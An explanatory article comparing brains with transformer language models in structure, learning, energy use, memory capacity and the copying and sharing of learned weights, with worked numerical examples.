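# Brains and transformer models compared: hardware, learning rules and deployment

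## What a brain and a transformer each consist of

A brain is an organ of living cells that controls an animal's body and behaviour. A transformer is a kind of artificial neural network, a computer program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and most large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use it or a close variant. Both brains and transformers store what they have learned in the strengths of connections between units, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out. AI took this principle from neuroscience, but the units themselves have much less in common.

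### Neurons, synapses and brain regions

The neuron is the brain's basic working cell. It has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep potassium concentrated inside and sodium outside, which holds the inside of the cell at about −60 millivolts. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input can produce more of them but not bigger ones. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the areas that handle learning, memory and decisions are silent most of the time. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses a whole-brain average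 of about 0.7 spikes per second per neuron.

A synapse is where a signal passes from one neuron to the next. When a spike arrives there, the axon releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell. Some, such as glutamate, make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and others, such as GABA, make it less likely. The strength of a synapse is the size of this effect, and it changes with activity, a property called synaptic plasticity. Some of these changes fade within a tenth of a second, while others last from minutes to days or longer. Chiel and colleagues note that the lasting changes inspired the adjustable weights of artificial networks.

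Some transmitters, called neuromodulators, also drift out of the synapse and act on cells some distance away, so one release can affect many neurons at once. Dopamine is the neuromodulator that matters most for learning. Some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) describes dopamine as a possible global error signal but doubts that such a broad signal could be the main way the brain selects which synapses to change.

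The standard count of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is based on four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five elderly women, using the same method, points to between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. The number of synapses is far less certain. Most sources give 10^14 to 10^15, often without a citation, as AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* points out. Its own estimate is 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. As a rough check, *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, and Chiel and colleagues give about 10,000 inputs per neuron in cognitive areas, which gives 1.6 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex alone.

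Five regions come up repeatedly in comparisons with AI. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, does most of the processing behind perception, language and planning. The hippocampus is important for forming and retrieving memories; *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US neurological institute NINDS, compares it to an indexer. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, which help to start and combine movements. One hypothesis is that the cortex predicts actions and the basal ganglia use reinforcement learning to select which ones to carry out. *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (2024) turns this hypothesis into a working program. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, sleep and temperature, and the brainstem controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes.

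In recent atlases of the mouse brain, the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum consist of many copies of relatively few cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a much greater variety. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) propose that the repetitive regions learn during an animal's lifetime and that the varied ones hold drives and reflexes that evolution has built in. The cell counts fit this proposal but can't establish it. The supposedly innate regions are also not fully fixed, since the balance between drives shifts at puberty, for instance.

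### One token through a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the input is "The key opens the", each word is one token, and the model has to supply the next token. The model's weights are stored numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an open model from China, has 1.6 trillion of them.

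The program first looks up the final "the" in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. This step is called the embedding. In the larger DeepSeek-V4, each vector has 7,168 numbers. Word order matters, so the model also needs each token's position, which transformers usually supply at the embedding or inside attention.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Three tables of weights turn each token's vector into a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). For the final "the", the model multiplies its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, which gives each token j a score:

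sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by taking exp(sⱼ) and dividing by the sum over all tokens. Say the scores are 0 for "The", 3 for "key", 2 for "opens" and 0 for the final "the" itself. The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the shares come to about 0.03, 0.68, 0.25 and 0.03. The output is the average of the four value vectors in these proportions, and the model adds it to the vector for "the", which now carries information mostly about "key". A real layer does this many times in parallel, with different weights each time, and models with very long inputs use shortcuts that skip or compress some of the earlier tokens.

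The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the original vector. DeepSeek-V4 has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and selects six for each token, so processing a token uses only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion weights.

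The vector goes through 61 such layers, each with attention and a feed-forward network. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for "door", 0.2 for "lock" and small amounts for everything else. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Everything the model computes from an input, from the queries to the final probabilities, is an activation, a temporary value that depends on that input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next. The shares in the attention step are often called "attention weights", but they are activations. The context window is the span of tokens the model can take into account at once, up to a million in DeepSeek-V4. Long inputs produce many activations. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that with 32,000 tokens of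 input, a single standard attention layer in a model of about 7 billion weights has to keep 268 million numbers. Anything outside the window affects the output only if training has left a trace of it in the weights or another program puts it back into the input.

### Two things called "neuron"

The units of a feed-forward layer also go by the name of neurons, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Such a unit computes

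y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, weights of 0.5 and −1, and no constant, inputs of 4 and 1 give an output of 1, while inputs of 1 and 4 give zero.

A single unit of this kind cannot compute some simple functions, such as exclusive-or (XOR), which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit turns on when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. It has to stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It has to turn on for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. Artificial networks can compute XOR with an extra layer of units, and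 according to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*, people long expected biology to need more complex structures for it too.

*Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews evidence that a neuron's dendrites produce their own electrical events, and that in human cortex one type, driven by calcium, can compute XOR within a single branch. Another type occurs only when a transmitter arrives at a spot where the voltage is already raised. It lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads about 30 micrometres, so it works roughly as a local test for whether the two conditions coincide. Neurons also have dynamics that a weighted sum lacks. Some fire rhythmically without any input, and some switch between silence and regular bursts.

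It is less clear how much of this affects what a network can do. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports on artificial networks trained to imitate single neurons. At every depth tried, the networks imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat one, which suggests that the human neuron does more computing, although both neurons were detailed simulations. Etter, however, describes a biological constraint that seems to make little difference. A real neuron is generally either excitatory or inhibitory, whereas an artificial unit can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. Networks that obey the biological constraint can train just as efficiently, provided that inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and scaled. Hu and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how finely to divide a dendrite into separate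 processors.

The size of a brain and a transformer is best compared by counting synapses and weights, which match more closely than the brain's 86 billion neurons and a model's artificial ones. A human brain has roughly 60 to 600 times as many synapses as DeepSeek-V4 has weights, though a synapse is a changing chemical structure and a weight is one number.

### Training, freezing and use

A language model is trained in distinct stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them unusually fully, because the institute behind it releases the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished model. Training starts with random weights. In pretraining, the model processes text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed. The first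 used 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering. The second used 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents, to extend the context window to about 65,000 tokens.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers first learned to imitate worked examples. It then trained on pairs of responses, which made it more likely to produce the better response in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and received rewards, often from a program that checked the mathematics or ran the code. For the model with 32 billion weights, the stages up to the long documents took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 Nvidia chips, and post-training took about nine days. The order is much the same for other models, including the one described in *Instella-MoE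 Technical Report* (2026), which was trained entirely on AMD chips.

When training ends, the developers freeze the weights and deploy copies of the model. A conversation changes the activations and the text in the context window, and some systems keep notes in outside files, but the weights do not change. A new version requires another round of training.

Brains have no equivalent of the moment when a transformer's weights are frozen. Olin-Ammentorp observes that natural intelligence does not need separate phases for training and inference (running a finished model), and Etter considers such a separation unlikely in the brain. People form short-term memories within seconds, consolidate knowledge during hours of sleep and build skills over days to months, all while continuing to act. Brains do change with age, and Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain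 in 2025* (2025) refers to "eras", but these are periods of growth and rewiring in a brain that is in use throughout. A three-year-old, for example, already talks using the same synapses that are still changing as the child learns to talk.

### Five respects of comparison

Earlier comparisons used fewer categories. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, 2016) focused on what brains and networks optimise and the structure within which they do it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* names three ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. A comparison with a working language model also needs to cover the physical material and what happens during use.

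| Respect | Meaning | Brain | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The material and devices in which the computation runs | Living tissue, on about 20 watts | Silicon chips, mostly in data centres |
| Learning rule | The procedure that changes each connection | Synaptic plasticity; the exact rule is unknown | Backpropagation, which computes each weight's effect on the error, followed by a small adjustment |
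| Objective | The quantity that learning pushes up or down | Probably several, including innate rewards | Error in predicting the next token, later ratings and rewards |
| Deployment | Whether connections change during use | They do, throughout life | Weights stay frozen |
| Architecture | The fixed plan of units and connections | Distinct regions with many loops between them | A stack of similar layers |

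Researchers can change one of these and leave the others nearly the same. Merrill and colleagues took the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 design and replaced the attention in three quarters of its layers with a recurrent mechanism, which reads tokens in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The objective was still next-token prediction, backpropagation still adjusted the weights, and the weights were still frozen in the finished model. The altered model reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. At the end of pretraining it scored lower than the original on code, 17.1 against 19.6, though it moved slightly ahead after the next stage. The new model also had slightly more weights, 7.0 billion against 6.8 billion, and a few training settings differed, but most of the gain very likely comes from the architecture.

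Nobody can change the layout of a human brain's cortex while keeping its synapses and drives the same. So when a person can do something that a language model can't, or the reverse, the cause could lie in any of the five respects or in several of them.

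## Energy and memory in neural tissue and in AI chips

A synapse stores its strength in its physical structure, such as the size of the contact, and applies it there when a spike arrives. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units every time it uses them. This separation of memory and processor, called the von Neumann architecture, accounts for much of the time and energy used per token.

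### Moving weights and moving signals

Nvidia's H100 holds 80 GB in the memory packaged beside its processor, but only about 84 MB on the processor itself. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights takes up 10 GB, so more than 99% of it is off the processor at any moment. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip's top reading speed as 3.35 TB per second and its peak arithmetic speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. To generate one token for a single user, the GPU has to read all 10 GB, which takes 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 20 billion operations, and takes a hundredth of a millisecond at the peak rate. The arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time but still draw power, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic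 Attention* (2026) points out.

Reading from memory also takes much more energy than the arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives figures for the newest generation of this memory that work out at 41 GB read per joule, so reading 10 GB takes about 0.24 J. The arithmetic takes about 0.007 J, even counting the H100's full 700 W while it runs. For single operations the gap can be much wider. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 65,000 times as much. Ma and Patterson also report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

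The cortex, like a GPU, uses more energy for communication than for computation. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the cortex's energy use between the two, counting spikes and the other energy used to send signals over a distance as communication. A preprint of the same work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 W for computation and 3.5 W for communication. These figures measure power supplied by ATP, the molecule that powers processes in cells, whereas the usual figure of 20 W for the brain refers to the glucose it takes in. The split depends on how the energy is counted, and a first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gave 0.2 W for computation and a ratio of just over 20. The brain does, however,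 avoid moving stored synaptic strengths, because a spike is a very small message and each synapse it reaches already holds its own strength.

### Analog, digital and hybrid signals

GPUs are digital. They represent a number as a string of bits, each on or off, and every circuit restores its output to one of those two states. An analog system represents a number by a quantity that varies continuously, such as a voltage. This can save a lot of circuitry, because two currents that flow into the same point add up by themselves, while a digital adder needs several logic gates for every bit. The drawback is noise, because an analog stage passes small errors on to the next instead of removing them.

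Whether analog or digital computation uses less energy depends on the precision required. Sarpeshkar (2014) calculated in *Analog synthetic biology* that, below a certain precision, adding two numbers inside a yeast cell takes less energy and fewer molecules with analog addition than with digital. Electronic circuits show the same tendency. An analog crossbar is a grid of wires with a small adjustable resistor at each crossing. The resistors act as weights, and the currents in each column add up to a weighted sum. *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* calculates that, where noise is the limit, each extra bit of output precision quadruples the energy, so going from 4 bits to 8 would take 256 times as much.

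A third option is to combine analog and digital computation. Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) argued that the most efficient system is a hybrid that spreads information over many wires, each of moderate precision, and that the brain probably works this way. Neurons fit this description fairly well. Voltages in their dendrites vary continuously, while their spikes are all-or-none and regenerate as they travel down the axon. The timing of a spike can still vary continuously, so spikes aren't digital in the way a computer's memory is. Sarpeshkar considered this hybrid design an underappreciated reason for the brain's low power consumption, which he put at 12 W.

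### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains with language models by the energy each uses per word. A brain uses about 20 W, or 20 joules per second. People speak at around 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second, so each word takes about 6 J. The figure falls to 4 J at 300 words a minute and rises to 12 J at 100. The paper counts two tokens per word, so 6 J per word is 3 J per token.

Current models can use less energy than this. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a single Nvidia B200. In ordinary conversation, the model used 0.209 J per token with 128 requests running at once and 0.151 J with 512, or about 0.42 and 0.30 J per word. This is 14 to 20 times less than the brain's 6 J. The measurements cover only the GPU, and AI chips account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so the total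 energy could be up to twice as high, which would still be far below the brain's figure.

However, the amount of work each word represents varies. With its reasoning mode on, the same model wrote an average of 7,035 tokens for each graduate-level science question and used 2,192 J per answer, compared with 95 J for a conversational reply. A brain uses 2,192 J in 110 seconds, so an expert who answered in a minute would use less energy than the model, while one who needed an hour would use over 30 times as much.

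### Why chips need many users at once

The low figures depend on batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The GPU reads a weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so the requests share the cost of reading. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

A chip that processes b requests in a batch uses k/b + m joules per token, where k is the energy each step uses regardless of batch size, mostly to read the weights, and m is the energy each request adds. If, for illustration, k is 20 J and m is 0.2 J, each token uses 20.2 J with one request, 0.4 J with 100 and 0.22 J with 1,000, after which larger batches would save little more. Under these assumptions, the chip needs at least eight requests per batch to get below the brain's 3 J per token.

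Vellaisamy and colleagues measured the effect on an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, used about 4.9 J per token when it served one request and about 0.6 J when it served 16 at once. Even this fairly small model therefore used nearly 10 J per word when serving one user, more than the brain uses. The experiment ran on ordinary research software, and a server tuned for production would probably use less energy. Part of the energy used for a single request goes to static power, which a GPU draws whether or not its circuits are busy.

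The formula works less well when inputs or outputs get long. Each request has its own keys and values for all earlier tokens, which the GPU has to read again for every new token and can't share across the batch. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the keys and values for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 take up about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 128,000, more than the 16 GB of weights. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests of a smaller model, a batch of 16 cut the energy per token 11-fold when the input was 512 tokens long, but less than 4-fold at 4,096 tokens. Longer outputs also raised the energy per token, from 0.55 J at 128 tokens to 2.4 J at 8,192 for the 8-billion-weight model in a batch of 16. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token.

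How a chip is used determines whether the brain should be compared with its batched or unbatched energy use. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which supplied the measurements for Olin-Ammentorp's comparison, criticises tests with one request at a time because commercial services don't run that way. This is a fair criticism for a chatbot in a data centre. But the unbatched figure is the relevant one for a robot acting on its own, which is closer to an animal because it has a single stream of input and no other users to share the energy use.

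### How much of the brain's power to count

While someone talks, the brain is also seeing, hearing, keeping the person upright and regulating the heartbeat. Olin-Ammentorp still counts the full 20 W because these other processes are not optional. That is reasonable for estimating the energy needed to keep a speaker functioning, but the same reasoning applies to the rest of the body, since a brain can't work without a heart and lungs. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports that the brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy. Counting the whole body, at about 100 W, gives 30 J per word.

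*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) estimates that only about 6.2 W of the brain's power becomes available as ATP, with most of the rest lost as heat. Levy and Calvert's figure for cortical computing is far smaller.

| What is counted | Power | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 100 W | 30 J |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 6 J |
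| ATP available in the brain | 6.2 W | 1.9 J |
| Computing in the cortex | 0.1 W | 0.03 J |
| Qwen 3 32B on a B200, 512 requests at once | | 0.3 J |

The chip's energy per word is lower than the figures in the first three rows and higher than the fourth. The chip's figure includes all the electricity the GPU draws, even for waste heat and idle circuits, so the last two brain figures include too little for a fair comparison. The whole-brain figure is closer, but it probably includes too much, since the brain still uses nearly all of its 20 W when a person stops talking. A heavily batched chip very likely uses less energy per word than a brain, but the exact factor of 14 to 20 doesn't mean much.

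### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp's next estimate, which does not depend on language, counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, that is 7 × 10^13 operations per second. At 20 W, this works out to 3.5 trillion operations per joule, or 35 trillion with 10^15 synapses. AI Impacts' narrower range for the number of synapses would give between about 6 and 11 trillion.

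The H100's advertised peak is 2.8 trillion operations per joule at 16-bit precision. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses are below 3.5 trillion, though some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed that figure. Chip ratings somewhat overstate the chips' efficiency relative to synapses, because they assume that all the arithmetic units are busy and usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while a synapse's single operation corresponds to both.

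It is harder to say whether a synaptic event is one operation at all. Chiel and colleagues argue that nobody can state the brain's efficiency in terms of operations until there is a biological unit of computation, which they call a "BioFlop", after the floating-point operations (flops) of computers. They add that the unit may be hard to define because so much of the brain's computing is analog. Computing inside dendrites makes operations harder still to count.

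Estimates of the brain's efficiency depend heavily on the unit of computation. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), simulating one compartment of a neuron takes about 1.2 million operations per second with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard mathematical description of how a cell produces spikes. With one compartment for each of 86 billion neurons, the brain would be doing the equivalent of 10^17 operations per second, or about 5,000 trillion per joule. Realistic dendrites need many compartments, which would raise these figures. Chiel and colleagues cite an estimate that mimicking the whole brain, as far as its computations are known, would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

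The resources needed to imitate a system are a poor measure of how much useful computing it does. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers uses 200 J on a task for which a GPU's arithmetic units need less than a trillionth of a joule, but the GPU isn't hundreds of trillions of times more efficient in general. Similarly, simulating every ion current in a neuron may reproduce much detail that has no bearing on what the neuron contributes. One operation per synaptic event is probably too low a count, but it isn't a strict minimum, because transmitter release is partly random and a spike can reach a synapse without having any effect.

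Efficiency per operation also matters less if one system needs far fewer operations. When every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling the number of units quadruples the number of weights, and a GPU normally multiplies all of them, even where the input is zero. Chiel and colleagues report that energy use therefore grows with the square of the number of units in such hardware, but only in proportion to the number of neurons in a brain, where both connections and activity are sparse. Models like DeepSeek-V4 are also partly sparse, because they use only a few of their experts for each token.

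### Storage

To estimate the brain's memory, Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, a figure derived from how much synapses vary in size and equivalent to about 26 distinguishable strengths. This gives 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 TB, for 10^14 synapses and 590 TB for 10^15. The largest of the 170 systems in the survey stores 288 GB, 200 to 2,000 times less. Going by Ma and Patterson's table, one of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs can hold at most about 550 GB using the memory that arrived in 2026, so even the lower estimate for the brain is more than 100 times larger.

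Data centres link many chips, and about 740 H100s could together hold 59 TB, the brain's estimated capacity. At full power, they would draw half a megawatt. The 59 TB is an estimate of how much the brain could store, rather than how much a person knows. The useful total may be smaller, because many synapses may store much the same information. It could also be larger, because the estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse leaves out properties such as how reliably a synapse releases transmitter.

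Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards, to get ten times the capacity at similar read speeds. Flash wears out after repeated writing, which is acceptable for weights that stay frozen during use but much less so for weights that change all the time.

### The energy cost of learning

At 100 W, a human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a model of about 10 billion weights. This figure includes the whole body because the body may be involved in gathering the experience that a person learns from. The estimate per word included only the brain, which uses 4.4 MWh in 25 years.

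The amount of training data matters as much as the number of weights in determining the energy needed to train a model. Patel and Singh estimate 8.4 × 10^22 operations for the smallest Llama 2, which has about 7 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, and 7.2 × 10^23 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion. Even if H100s ran at their advertised peak throughout, the newer model would need about 71 MWh, over three times the energy a person uses in 25 years. Real training runs are less efficient. Patel and Singh also cite 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, which is nearly 60 times a person's 25-year use.

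Reading weights from memory is much less of a problem in training than in text generation, because training processes many tokens at once and uses each weight it reads in many calculations. Training uses a lot of energy mainly because it processes so many tokens. A person learns to talk from far less language, but that amount leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person started learning. A single training run can also serve every copy of a model.

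### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and processing together and by using artificial neurons that compute only when a spike arrives. Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (2023) describes several large systems. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, and Intel's Loihi are fully digital. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits for individual neurons and digital signals between them, close to the hybrid that Sarpeshkar attributes to the brain.

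These chips have done very well on some tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, report that Loihi solved sparse-coding problems (finding a few components that together reproduce a signal) up to 100,000 times faster than a conventional processor, using as little as a millionth of the energy. However, the comparison was with a general-purpose processor, and sparse coding suits spiking hardware unusually well. Physics Today reports that Sandia National Laboratories used Loihi to simulate radiation spreading through a material at nearly the speed of conventional hardware, using far less energy. Spiking networks have also become more accurate. One method converts an ordinary trained network into a spiking one that scores 83.8% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

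Neuromorphic chips have not replaced GPUs for large language models. Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic hardware is not ready for production at the scale of the leading models. Al Mubasher and Awad find that researchers still train large spiking networks on GPUs, using a form of backpropagation, and then move them to neuromorphic chips. Some chips can learn on their own, but only with local rules, and no local rule yet matches backpropagation in large networks. The field also lacks mature software and agreed measures of performance.

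More conventional designs move memory closer to the arithmetic. Cerebras and Groq filled large chips with fast on-chip memory, but language models outgrew it and both later had to add external memory, according to Ma and Patterson. Putting small processors inside the memory chips could raise the amount of data read per watt five- to tenfold. The software would then have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely communicate, which Ma and Patterson consider too difficult for data centres. They prefer to put the processors on separate chips near the memory, which raises the data read per watt only two- to fivefold but allows pieces hundreds of times larger. On phones, where models are smaller and there is only one user, they think processing inside the memory could work.

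## Whether learned knowledge can be copied

The weights of a language model are a file. A company can copy the file, load it onto different GPUs in another data centre and have a second model that behaves like the first. Nobody can do this with the synapses of a brain. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton called a computation "immortal" if its learned weights work on other machines and "mortal" if they work only on the hardware where they were learned.

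### Weights that fit only one chip

Hinton had in mind hardware whose components vary in ways that nobody has measured. Learning can exploit these variations, but the resulting weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

When an analog chip is trained using errors measured on its own hardware, the learned weights compensate for that chip's fixed flaws, so they work less well on any other chip. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of training for an analog crossbar. Suppose a manufacturing flaw in one connection makes every signal 1.2 times as strong as it should be. If the network needs a weight of 0.6 there, training will settle on a stored value of 0.5, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. On a second chip, the same connection might make signals only 0.8 times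 as strong as they should be. The stored 0.5 then acts as a weight of 0.4, which is a third too low, and every other connection is off by a different amount.

Digital chips avoid the problem because every operation they carry out comes from a fixed list, the instruction set, and small differences between circuits don't affect the results. Kleiner defines an immortal computation as one built entirely from reference operations of this kind. Two GPUs may still add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the output token, but the weights work equally well on both.

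### How copies of a model pool what they learn

To train a large model, developers start many copies with the same weights and give each copy different text. Each copy computes how every weight should change to reduce its error on that text. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, average them weight by weight and all apply the average, so they are identical again before the next step.

Say a weight is 0.50 and four copies propose changes of +0.04, −0.02, +0.03 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, and all four copies set the weight to 0.52. Each copy has now learned something from text that only the other three processed. The copies could also apply their own changes first, which gives 0.54, 0.48, 0.53 and 0.53, and then average the weights. The result is 0.52 again, because in plain gradient descent

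average of (w − ηgᵢ) = w − η × average of gᵢ

where w is the shared starting weight, gᵢ is copy i's gradient (how fast its error rises as the weight rises) and η is the step size. The two methods give different results if the copies take many steps before averaging, since each copy then calculates its gradients from different weights. Hinton accordingly describes copies that learn a tiny bit, share and start again, in an interview for Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

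Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took 47 days. It would have taken up to 132 years on a single chip.

### Why two brains can't average their synapses

Averaging weights only makes sense if each weight has the same function in every copy. Suppose two small networks both compute x₁ − x₂ for positive inputs. In network A, the first hidden unit passes on x₁, the second passes on x₂, and the output adds the first and subtracts the second. In network B, the hidden units are swapped, so the output subtracts the first and adds the second. Averaging the two networks' weights makes each hidden unit compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and sets both output weights to (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

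Two brains match far less closely than these networks do. They differ in the number of neurons and in which neurons connect to which, so most synapses in one brain have no counterpart in the other to average with. In the Sana interview, Hinton adds that neurons also differ in their properties, and that each brain has learned to use the particular properties of its own neurons. Even a perfect list of one person's synaptic strengths would therefore be useless in another person's brain.

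### Sharing weights compared with teaching

People have to pass on knowledge through speech, writing or demonstration. In an interview excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share knowledge. His estimate assumes about one bit per connection, but the actual number is often several times higher.

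Speech is much slower. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, and usually less because listeners can partly predict it. At 200 words a minute, that is at most 55 bits per second. Conveying a trillion bits would take nearly 600 years of uninterrupted talking, compared with 2.5 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. The link is about seven billion times faster, so Hinton's figure of "millions of times" in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025 was cautious.

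However, the number of bits sent is a poor measure of learning. Since the copies start out identical, any of them could compute another's update by processing the same text, so the update can't contain more information than the text did. A million words hold at most 17 million bits, so sending the text would have taken about 60,000 times fewer bits than sending the trillion-bit update.

Copies of a model can share what they learn from a text without each having to read it. People can send each other a million words in an instant, but the recipient needs about 55 hours to read them at 300 words a minute. If a thousand copies of a model each process a million words and average their weight changes, every copy benefits from a billion words, which would take one person more than six years to read day and night. In his 2023 lecture for the University of Toronto's *Visionary Thinkers*, Hinton gave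 this kind of sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, which is closer to teaching than to copying. The two networks don't need matching connections, so they can differ in size and design. Hinton regards conversation as a form of distillation, in which the listener adjusts their connections until they would have said the same thing.

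Ordinary distillation between language models still has an advantage over speech, because the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose that after "The key opens the", the teacher gives "door" 0.6 and "lock" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.1. Training with the usual error changes each token's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. With the full probabilities as targets, the changes are proportional to +0.3 for "door" and +0.1 for "lock", which move the student toward the teacher on both. If the student receives only the word "door", as in speech, the target is 1 for "door" and 0 for everything else, so the changes are proportional to +0.7 and −0.1. The student then makes "lock" less likely, although the teacher's probability for it is twice the student's.

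This corrects itself over many repetitions. The teacher would say "lock" a fifth of the time, so the average push would be 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.1, the same as before. But people rarely hear the same sentence many times with different endings, which is partly why Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

### Copying a trained model onto analog chips

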